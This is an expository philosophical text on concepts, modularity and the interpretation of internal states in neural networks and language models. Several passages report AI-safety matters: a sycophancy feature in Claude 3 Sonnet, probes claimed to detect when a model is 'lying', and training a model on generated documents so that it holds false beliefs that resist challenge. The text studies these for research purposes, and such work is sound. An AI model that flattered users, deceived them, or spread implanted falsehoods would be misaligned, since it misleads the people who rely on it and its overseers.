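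For adults, who plainly do have colour concepts, Block relies on a patient who had been an expert on car paint before a stroke. He could still say that cotton is white and flamingos are pink, and he gave the usual colour for 16 of 20 objects when he heard their names. But he was very bad at naming colours he saw, except for black, white and grey. He could still judge whether two colours belonged to the same category, at the low end of the normal range, and his success at naming a colour didn't predict his success at categorising it. This suggests that adults keep perceptual colour categories alongside their colour concepts, but the evidence comes from one patient with brain damage and doesn't show whether the categories and concepts have different contents.

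### Searching a rectangular room

Toddlers also seem to ignore colour when they have lost their bearings. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke (1994) had children aged 18 to 24 months watch an adult hide a toy in one corner of a small rectangular room, about four feet by six. A parent then covered the child's eyes and turned her round several times before she looked for the toy.

If the toy is in a corner with a short wall on its left and a long wall on its right, the corner diagonally opposite fits the same description. A child who remembers only the shape of the room should therefore search those two corners equally often, while a child who guesses should search all four equally often. In an all-white room, the toddlers divided their searches about equally between the two matching corners, as rats had done in earlier experiments by Ken Cheng.

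Hermer and Spelke then made one short wall bright blue. Only one corner now had a blue wall on its left, so the colour was enough to find the toy. Adults used it, but the toddlers kept searching both matching corners about equally. They could see the wall, and in other tasks children of this age used colours and patterns to find things. Hermer and Spelke inferred that the system that determines which way a person is facing is encapsulated and takes in only the shape of the surroundings.

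Spelke suggested that adults overcome this limit through language, because a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) asked adults to repeat recorded speech aloud while they reoriented themselves. The adults searched the two matching corners, much as the toddlers had. When they clapped to a rhythm instead, they used the blue wall to tell the corners apart.

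If this interpretation were right, it would be a striking example of isolation, since a child would represent the room's shape and the wall's colour separately and be unable to combine them until she had the words. Later results have weakened the interpretation. Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe (2002) found that young children who ignored the coloured wall in the small room used it in a room measuring eight feet by twelve. Monkeys and fish, which have no language, can also use a coloured wall. Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) found that adults could use the wall while repeating speech if the experimenters clearly explained the task beforehand, or if the room was larger. In the small room, a spatial task interfered with their use of the wall at least as much as repeating speech did.

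Newcombe proposes that people and animals combine whatever cues they have and give more weight to the reliable ones. A distant wall is a better guide to direction than a near one, because its direction hardly changes when you take a few steps. Spelke and her colleagues have defended a version of the module, proposing that children find their bearings from shape alone and then use colour separately to mark where the toy is. Both explanations allow shape to be especially important to reorientation, but they differ on whether anything prevents colour from affecting it.

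We learn more from these experiments about what enters the system than about what comes out. Even if a child's sense of direction depends only on the shape of the room, she might think about the result with ordinary concepts such as CORNER and TOY. The toddlers went to a corner to find a toy, so the result could at least guide a deliberate search.

### Core cognition

Spelke and Susan Carey think that infants are born with several specialised systems for understanding the world, which Carey calls core cognition. These systems cover physical objects and their causal interactions, number, and the actions of agents. According to Block, Carey holds in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that each system has innate perceptual mechanisms for picking out the things it deals with. She also holds that its representations have innate conceptual roles, so she counts their content as conceptual.

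In one of Carey's examples, eight-month-olds watched an object slide behind a screen, and then saw a second object slide out from the other side, as if the first had hit it. When the screen was removed, they looked longer if the objects stopped short of each other than if they made contact. Carey concludes that the infants had inferred the contact behind the screen. They had not seen a collision, so their representation of a cause must have done more than register what was visible.

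Block replies that infants also look longer at a new colour, although he thinks they have no working colour concepts. A perceptual system could keep updating a model of the scene and react when the scene no longer fitted it, without predicting or inferring anything. He thinks there are perceptual representations of causes and numbers, and also concepts of them that people apply almost automatically. In that case, core cognition would be a mixture of perception and thought, and researchers would have to determine case by case which of the two produced an infant's response.

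The evidence for thought is stronger in older children. Experimenters showed kindergartners and first-graders, who had not learned division, that a "magic" sound halved a group of blue dots. They then hid a new group of blue dots behind a box, played the sound, and asked whether there were now more blue dots behind the box or more red dots in view. The children were right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Block agrees that the children were doing a cognitive task and that they used perceptual estimates of number to do it.

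Carey's view separates conceptual content from general availability. A representation of a cause might support inferences about contact and movement but none about guidebooks or neighbours. A defender of step 1 could still say that it has the content of CAUSE, if those few inferences are the characteristic ones. Step 4 would then fail for this specialised system, for much the same reason that a parser might have the content of NOUN. Holists would disagree, and so would anyone who requires concepts to combine freely across different subjects. The experiments can show which inferences infants draw without settling which ones CAUSE requires.

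### Concepts as an interface

If modules deliver representations that aren't yet concepts, something has to connect those representations with reasoning. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea proposes that concepts make the connection, by playing a role in both general reasoning and special-purpose systems. General reasoning combines concepts in new ways and can follow rules, such as modus ponens, that apply to any subject. Special-purpose systems contain detailed information about particular matters, such as how things look, move or feel, and process it in their own ways.

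Suppose a woman walking her dog hears from another walker that there is a snake under the next bridge. She can't see the snake, so her thought begins with words. Thinking of the snake, the dog and the bridge together lets her imagine the dog running ahead and pushing its nose into the grass. She may never have stored the belief that her dog would do this. Systems that normally help her perceive and predict movement supply this expectation, and she can then conclude that the dog should go on its lead. On Shea's account, much of our thinking draws on special-purpose systems in this way, by running a simulation and then reasoning from the result.

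Shea's encyclopedia article allows that a concept may occur inside a special-purpose system, for instance as a label on a mental map of places, so the account doesn't require every output to be nonconceptual. A representation counts as a concept because the thinker can use it as a recombinable part of deliberate thought. The snake detector's firing fails this test because it isn't connected to the rest of what the walker thinks about snakes. She can't set it off by thinking of a snake, and it doesn't make her think of one. On Shea's theory of content, it might still represent a snake.

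The car-paint expert's difficulties look like damage to an interface of this kind. He had perceptual categories for colours and knew what colour blood is, but he could get from the perception to the concept only indirectly. When he saw a red sample, he sometimes worked out its name by reasoning that it was the colour of blood and so must be red. Shea's account leaves open whether RED and the perceptual category had the same content before the stroke, and how the brain translates one sort of representation into the other.

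Access through an interface can also be very partial. A linguist who wants to know whether a sentence is grammatical can say it to herself and notice whether it sounds wrong. She is deliberately using her parser on a sentence that nobody has spoken, and she can treat the result as evidence for or against a theory, but she still has no access to the parser's rules.

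## What a label on a network's internal state claims

Researchers can record and change any state of an artificial neural network while it runs, which a linguist can't do when studying her own parser. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowing all of a network's arithmetic doesn't tell researchers how it performs its task. To explain that, researchers label the states they record with words such as "plural subject" or "Golden Gate Bridge". As with the label "snake" on the walker's detector, they can claim more or less by using these words.

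### How researchers attach words to activity

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate how this works with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word into a list of numbers, then revises these lists in many stages called layers. Each layer moves information from earlier words to later ones and does arithmetic on each list. The prediction depends only on the final list for "in", so whatever makes "Louisiana" likely must have reached that list by the last layer. The list for a given word at a given layer is called an activation vector. In large models it contains thousands of numbers, and we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

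A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. To make one for plural subjects, they collect vectors from many sentences, mark which sentences have a plural subject, and find weights that separate the two groups. A common kind of probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot stands for multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. Adding b gives a total, which the function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is −1. The vector (2, 1) gives a total of 2 and a probability of about 0.88, while (0, 1) gives −2 and about 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of activation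 vectors, and the probability rises as h moves in that direction.

With a probe, researchers have to decide in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder lets them start without a list of properties. It is a second, smaller kind of network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few ingredients:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction in h, and c is a constant vector. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any given input. Researchers look at the inputs that make a given strength large and choose a label for what those inputs have in common. They call the direction a "feature", but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word sometimes refers to the vehicle and sometimes to the content. The direction in Claude's activations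 is a vehicle, and the bridge in San Francisco is what it supposedly represents.

In an intervention, researchers change h while the network is running and see what happens to the output. They can strengthen a direction d by replacing h with h + αd, where α sets how much of d they add. If d has length 1, they can remove it by replacing h with h − (h · d)d. For example, if h is (3, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then h · d is 2.6, and removing d leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along d.

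Such methods usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction that stays the same across contexts and is found in a single layer. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports criticism of these assumptions and adds that a network may represent the same thing in more than one way. So even if removing a direction has no effect, the network may still use the information in another form.

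### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit was most active for passages that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction, Claude kept writing about the bridge.

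The passages and pictures show that the feature correlates with the bridge, and amplifying the feature shows that it can affect what Claude writes. Researchers could get more evidence of the correlation by training a probe on passages about this bridge and other landmarks, then checking whether its weights point in roughly the same direction as the feature.

Amplifying the feature doesn't show how much it matters under ordinary conditions. Strong amplification might make Claude write about the bridge through a mechanism it hardly uses otherwise. Removing the feature's direction would be a better test. If Claude could then no longer name the bridge between San Francisco and Marin County, but could still answer questions about the Brooklyn Bridge, the feature would be contributing to its ordinary answers.

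Chalmers also notes that other bridges can activate the feature. Either the label is too narrow, or the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge and is sometimes wrong. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and more examples of what activates the feature won't solve it. Landau and Keren suggest studying how later parts of a network use a state. If a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge activated the feature and Claude then wrote about San Francisco fog, it would be natural to call the activation a mistake.

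### Four claims

At its weakest, a label on an internal state means that someone who knows the activation vector can read the named information off it. A stronger reading is that the network uses this information to produce some of its output. A still stronger reading is that the network uses it in many kinds of task, such as translating a travel guide, answering a geography question and planning a holiday. On the strongest reading, the state plays the same role in the network as the concept plays in human thought. A person with the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE can recognise the bridge from a description that doesn't name it, infer that it is in California, and wonder whether it is older than the Brooklyn Bridge.

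| What the label claims | What would support it | The bridge as an example |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be read off | A probe that succeeds on new examples, or a feature with a clear pattern of activity | The state tends to be active when the input concerns the bridge |
| The network uses it | An intervention that changes the output in a way that fits the label | Removing the state spoils answers about this bridge and spares those about others |
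| The network uses it across many tasks | The same intervention, with fitting effects in tasks of different kinds | Removing the state affects translations, directions and quizzes |
| It plays the role of the human concept | Evidence of wide use, together with new combinations and appropriate inferences | A description activates the state, and the state leads to conclusions about California |

A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from h. A network's last layer might multiply the first number in h by three and ignore the second. If the second number is always 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, a probe can classify every subject correctly, even though changing that number never changes the output. Like a tree ring, the number carries information that only an observer uses. Real networks are more complicated, but probe training has the same limitation, because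 it compares vectors with the researchers' own marks without testing what later layers do.

A powerful probe may also do some of the computation that researchers attribute to the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* asks whether a successful probe has interpreted the network's representation or "just learn[ed] the task itself". If a vector stores only the words of a sentence, a complicated classifier might learn to find the subject from them even though the network never did. Simpler probes reduce this risk. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews several other limitations of the method. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations between activations and the properties researchers look for.

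Combining a probe with an intervention can show more than a probe alone. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes could read off which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black piece on one square registered as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the information about the board to choose its moves.

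Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a further test on a version of the network trained without a quarter of the game tree. This version still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised sequences. It could evidently use what it had learned in positions missing from its training data, but it still had only one task, so the result doesn't establish the claim about many tasks.

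Evidence about recombination bears on the claim that a state plays the role of a concept. If a network only added one direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks pair each word with its position in the sentence. They approximate an activation vector with the formula W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where f is a "filler" such as *dogs*, r is a "role" such as object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b convert the sum of these products into a vector the same size as the activation vector.

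The formula closely matched vectors from seven language models. The researchers could also edit a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as though the lawyer were the clever one. Their method still worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when they had fitted the formula only to sentences that used the word in other positions.

This is much like the recombination that Evans believed thinking requires. But Syst's representations of letters could recombine too, although they helped only with reading aloud. To show that the state for "scientist" plays the role of the human concept, we would also need evidence about inferences, such as the step from "she is a scientist" to "she probably knows what an experiment is".

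### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. She divides a network into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output. A task D is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z if they carry information about Z, the network uses that information to perform D, and h(s) could in principle misrepresent Z for some input in D. She regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

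Yetman defines the information that two variables carry about each other as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) measures our uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) measures what remains once we know Y. Suppose half the sentences in a sample have plural subjects, and a state that is either on or off matches the subject 80% of the time, whether the subject is singular or plural. Knowing the state reduces our uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the state carries about 0.28 bits. Any amount above zero satisfies Yetman's condition of information, which is nearly identical to Harding's.

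Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a network that judges whether sentences are grammatical. The network wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires an internal state that can be wrong about a word's part of speech. For Harding, such a state is incorrect if it leads the downstream part of the network to process "waltzes" as though it had a property it lacks. The network then usually performs the task less well.

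Suppose this network has a state for nouns that contributes only to its judgements about grammaticality. The state can meet all three conditions, although it is more isolated than a stored rule in Stich's speaker. This is no objection to Harding, who says she is concerned only with subpersonal representations. But someone who learns that the state represents nouns by her standard shouldn't expect it to help the network translate the sentence or answer the question "Is 'waltzes' a noun?"

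Yetman objects that Harding's conditions tie representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how she gets between other places in the city. Yetman therefore holds that a state represents a property only if the system can exploit the state's information about the property, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

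These conditions are stricter, but an isolated state can still meet them. The noun state could support reliable judgements about an enormous variety of sentences. The snake detector is less likely to meet them, since Yetman contrasts representations with reflexes that link a stimulus directly to a response. Yetman doesn't claim that a state meeting these conditions is a concept, so the proposal doesn't conflict with the argument about isolated states.

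Yetman also drops the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A map that is correct only about Toronto's highways is as useful as a perfect map to a driver who never leaves them. The example shows that an inaccurate representation need not cause failure, but the map is still wrong about the side streets, so it isn't an example of a representation that can't be wrong.

### Standards for something like a belief

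Some labels claim that a network has beliefs. To test such a claim, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and affects the network's output. They propose four requirements that a state can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about most questions where we would expect the network to have true beliefs. A probe built by Azaria and Mitchell shows that accuracy alone can't identify belief. The probe was highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

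Coherence requires the state to be roughly consistent across logical combinations and rephrasings. If a network marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. But other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, can be just as coherent.

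Uniformity requires one way of decoding the state to work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating truth from falsehood could differ even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, and think better methods might reveal a more complicated pattern that still works across subjects.

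Finally, the network has to use the state as it would use a belief. Suppose a prompt describes someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers altered the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the sentence registered as false, the network might recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella.

A hypothetical network has a state that marks truth accurately, coherently and uniformly, but later layers use the state only when a prompt asks for the answer "true" or "false". Of the requirements, only use can reveal this isolation, and only if it is tested on other kinds of prompt. Marks and Tegmark tested for use by altering activations while a model answered just this kind of true-or-false question, so the isolated state would pass their test, even though altering it wouldn't change the advice about the umbrella.

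Isolation concerns what a state affects, so of Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements, use is the closest to Stich's inferential integration. The other three, accuracy, coherence and uniformity, concern which sentences the state deals with. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that researchers lack comprehensive tests for use. Since their requirements come in degrees, they could call the state in the invented network slightly belief-like, which seems fair.

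### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes finding a network's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing something. If a network has active representations of *kill* and *humans*, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know which, we don't know whether it is a goal, a prediction or something the network merely supposes.

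A feature may not correspond to a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, so the label "sycophancy" may describe a disposition of the model rather than something it represents.

To get from concepts to propositions, researchers need to find out how a network combines concepts. In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another to find which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover a claim such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers hopes that similar methods will one day produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's most significant goals and judgements. For a chess-playing system, it might record the goal of winning and the judgement, with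 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move would win.

Chalmers suggests that we can define "generalized propositional attitudes" that don't require a mind, in reply to the possible objection that a system without a mind can't have beliefs or goals. By this definition, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. It also fits a simple version of the principle connecting belief with action, since it turns on the heating when the room is too cold.

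The thermostat is also about as isolated as a system can be. It can't conclude that the pipes are safe from freezing or that someone has left a window open. So a log of generalized attitudes could be correct and help predict what a system will do, without showing that the system uses the logged states in more than one task. To infer from the entry "there is a black piece on e4" that an Othello network could also describe the board, we need evidence that the relevant states are connected.

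### Labels as useful descriptions

A researcher might reply that "Golden Gate Bridge" may simply be a convenient description, like Egan's gloss, that helps people understand and control the system, and that it was never meant to credit Claude with a human concept. Williams and colleagues give this reply some support by questioning whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into features. Depending on the experimenters' settings, a sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features, such as one for bridges, or many narrow ones, such as separate features for famous bridges. They recommend judging such divisions by how well they help us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

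On this approach, a label's quality depends partly on what someone wants to do with it. The 2024 label is excellent for making Claude write about the Golden Gate Bridge, but it could mislead someone counting how often a conversation mentions that bridge, because other bridges also activate the feature.

A useful label can still misdescribe how a network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its internal steps. Suppose one program multiplies by repeated addition and another looks up answers in a stored table. We could predict both programs' answers by thinking of them as adding, but labeling a state in the table "running total" would be a mistake.

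The reply is least convincing when people rely on what the label ordinarily implies. Azaria and Mitchell called their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. On the usual definition, a liar asserts something she doesn't believe, so a sentence can be false without being a lie. Williams and colleagues consider a weaker definition of deception, which requires only that a model's answers predictably mislead people. But they point out that researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's internal states assume that those states matter, not only the effects of its answers.

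Engineers who trust a model because its "lying" feature is inactive are relying on that feature to activate whenever the model's output conflicts with information the model uses elsewhere. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones gives them little reason to expect that it will.

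## How far stored information reaches inside language models

The network that used its truth state only for true-or-false questions was hypothetical. Whether real language models contain such isolated states depends on how information moves through their layers and what the models have learned to do with it.

### One stream and a fixed order

Fodor's modules keep their information in separate databases. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has no such partitions in its design. For each word, all its layers work on the same activation vector, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a "shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". If layer 5 adds a direction that stands for plural subjects, every later layer receives it, whether or not that layer uses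 it.

But the layers run in a fixed order. Layer 5's result can reach layer 6 or layer 30, but not layer 4, which has already finished. To continue the prompt "The singer of *Imagine* was born in the city of" with "Liverpool", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to his birthplace. Suppose two 32-layer networks each store both facts, one per layer, but in opposite orders.

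| Layer | Singer stored before birthplace | Birthplace stored before singer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Receives *Imagine* and adds Lennon | Receives no person, so adds no birthplace |
| 20 | Receives Lennon and adds Liverpool | Receives *Imagine* and adds Lennon |
| 32 | "Liverpool" is the likeliest next word | "Liverpool" is no likelier than before |

Both networks can answer who sang *Imagine* and where John Lennon was born, but only one can answer the combined question straight away. The extra words in the prompt don't help the other network, because the vector for "city" can receive what layer 20 added to the vector for *Imagine* only from layer 21 onwards. That network stores the birthplace in layer 10, which has already run by then.

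Writing out the intermediate step helps. If the network first writes "The singer was John Lennon", the name enters at the bottom of the network when the network predicts the following words, and layer 10 can then supply "Liverpool". Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning.

In the terms used for modules, Lennon's name at layer 20 is inaccessible to layer 10, and layer 10 is encapsulated against it. But this barrier is unrelated to subject matter and lasts only until the model outputs text. It also depends on where training happened to store the facts, since a second copy of the birthplace in layer 25 would let the model retrieve it after layer 20.

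When a model fails to combine two facts, there may therefore be a barrier between them, or the model may never have learned the link. Researchers can test this by putting the missing information into the right layer by hand and checking whether the rest of the network uses it. Biran and colleagues did something similar in 2024 and found that models often work out the middle item of a two-step question too late to use it. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), copying the late result back into an earlier layer could restore the answer, which means that layer order was a barrier in those cases.

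### Two facts learned separately

A correct answer about Lennon's birthplace doesn't prove that a model combined two facts, because it may have seen the question and answer together in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the single facts from every chain, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 chains they also included two-step questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so the models could learn to combine the facts. They then tested the models on two-step questions about the other 243 chains.

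The models learned the individual facts and did well on the test when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the right city about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another test question.

Layer order can't explain all of this. If the models had stored each fact in a random layer, the spouse fact would have come before the birthplace fact in half the chains, and the models should have answered about 50% of the questions. If they had stored two copies of each fact, about 83% of the chains would have been usable, because only one of the six possible orders puts both copies of the birthplace fact before both copies of the spouse fact.

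Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into the right order by training roughly the first twelve layers of Llama 3 8B on the spouses and the next twelve on the birthplaces. The test is imperfect because this training somewhat damaged the model's recall of single facts. The model could still answer some two-step questions when it wrote out the steps, but its immediate answers remained close to chance.

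The results were better when the related facts appeared in the same training document, when the researchers put them in the prompt among facts about ten other chains, or when only one of the facts was invented. In the last case, for example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, a real language, and then asked who created her favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of the questions about the real things. If it had combined its knowledge perfectly, it should have answered about 64% of the two-step questions, but it answered about 20%.

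No general barrier therefore separates newly learned facts from older knowledge. But a correct answer to "Who is Russ married to?" shows only that the model stores the fact and can repeat it. In the experiments that chained two invented facts, the model could not use the stored fact without writing it down.

Larger models may be better at this. On two-step questions about real people and things, the gap between immediate answers and those given after written reasoning seems to shrink as models grow, although memorised answers could account for some of the improvement. Balesni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found some mechanisms that combined two facts and others that took shortcuts.

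Balesni and colleagues kept related facts in logical order when they put them in the same document because of the reversal curse, a failure that Berglund and colleagues described and named in 2023. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to supply A when asked about B. For example, training on "Russ is married to Hay" makes "Hay" more likely after "Russ", but has little effect on what follows "Hay". Balesni and colleagues note that later studies found the same failure when the facts appeared in a model's original training data, so it isn't limited to facts added afterwards.

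The reversal curse looks like an unlearned link, since the model would have learned the missing direction from a sentence that began with Hay. But it still makes a stored fact unlike a belief, because a person who believes that Russ is married to Hay can normally say who is married to Hay. Saying that a model represents this fact may predict its answers only when the question starts with Russ.

### Facts a model can state but not use

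Balesni and colleagues suggested why the model failed to combine two invented facts. Learning that Russ is married to Hay may give the model a representation of Hay that is good for producing her name. To find her birthplace, it may need a representation like the one it has after reading her name, and the two might not be alike.

Shi tested a version of this idea on edited facts. Editing a fact means changing what a model has stored, for instance by training it on the statement that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model's answers to related questions should then change too, such as "Who is the head of state of her country?" In 2023, Cohen and colleagues called these changes ripple effects and found that editing methods often failed to produce them.

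Shi's experiments show the same failure in more recent models. After ordinary training on a new fact, three models with seven or eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers) could repeat the fact at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of 213 two-step questions whose first step was the new fact. Before this training, they had correctly answered between 51% and 54% of the corresponding questions about their original facts. A model with 14 billion parameters did only slightly better, at 38% after ordinary training.

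To find the layers where the second step takes in the country, Shi replaced the activation vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" with one from the same model's processing of a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Replacing it in the early and middle layers restored much of the model's ability to answer, but replacing it in late layers didn't help. After ordinary training, the original vector at that point was no closer to the one for Japan than it had been before the edit. The model could output "Japan", but the second step still used something more like her old country.

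When Shi inserted the vector for the new item into the edited models, their accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test rose from 21–28% to 35–55%. Inserting the vector for the old item or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The link from Japan to its head of state was therefore intact, but the model lacked a suitable representation of Japan at the point where that link begins.

Shi then changed the training to move the vector for "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" towards the vector for Japan. The three models now answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the two-step questions, more than they had answered with their original facts, although the training included no two-step questions. On Cohen and colleagues' test of ripple effects, they answered between 49% and 63%, compared with about 30% after a strong earlier method. The same architecture could therefore use the new facts once training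 had put them in the right form. The models had failed earlier because they had not learned to link the description to the vector for Japan. Layer order helps to explain why the missing link mattered, because a representation of Japan that appears only near the output comes too late for the next step.

Shi also repeated Balesni's test with one invented fact and one real one. Llama 3 8B scored 17% after ordinary training, close to the original result, and 49% after the new training. It scored 67% when the question named the real thing directly. The new training doesn't solve the problem of two invented facts, because it needs a representation that the model already has, and the model has none for someone like Hay.

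These results come from a preprint by one author, who tested the new method on fairly small models. The main score also counted any answer containing the right name as correct, and only one of two wordings had to succeed. Under a stricter score, the best model's result fell from 71% to 50%, still above the 35% it achieved with its own facts. The method also had side effects. After an edit, that model could still answer only 66% of the questions about other people's citizenship and similar facts that it had answered before, compared with 42% after ordinary training.

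An editing method called AlphaEdit preserved more than 90% of those neighbouring facts, but the knowledge it produced was more isolated. It attaches the new fact to the name of a person or thing. When the questions didn't include that name and the model had to work out who or what was meant, it answered only 2% to 12% of them. It is as if the walker knew that her neighbour had lost his python, but could use this only when somebody said his name.

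The claim "The model represents that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" can therefore be true of one layer and misleading about another. If a probe reads "Japan" from a late layer, we can expect the model to output "Japan". To predict its answer about her head of state, we need evidence from the layers where the second step begins.

### How deep an implanted fact goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant false facts so thoroughly that a model would treat them as true in many situations. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about each fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompts that told the model to accept the fact.

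One study tested three ways of implanting false facts in a language model, using 24 facts. For the one about cakes, the model had to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and training on documents both affected the answers to questions that never mentioned the fact, although they had much less effect when the fact was absurd. The third method, AlphaEdit, usually failed.

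Slocum and colleagues found much wider use than Balesni and colleagues did, but the two studies tested different things. Slocum and colleagues let the model write out its estimates, so the order of its layers didn't limit it. Their documents also came from a long description of a world in which the fact was true. That description included some of the fact's consequences, so the model may have learned some of these directly instead of inferring them. The results support the claim that the fact affects many tasks, but they don't show how many steps of reasoning connect it to each one.

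The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had only been prompted often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was very implausible. In another experiment with six facts, asking a different model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), made no consistent difference.

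One absurd fact was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The trained model used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Lewis's conflicting beliefs about the streets of Princeton. The model could draw on both the true and the false law, so neither was walled off, but which one it used depended on the kind of task. Saying that the model represents gravity as following an inverse cube law would therefore predict its calculations well but mislead us about its criticisms.

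Slocum and colleagues got a different result when they trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. This happened whether the false fact was implanted by training or by prompting, even though the prompted model often abandoned it under pressure. A model can therefore count as "representing *p* as true" by a probe's measure when it is only following a prompt.

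A harder test used 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true ones and 20 facts the researchers hadn't implanted. The researchers trained a probe on all but one fact and tested it on the one left out. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it misclassified all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A probe's ability to separate implanted facts from others doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. One such probe relied partly on features connected with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text is, and the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

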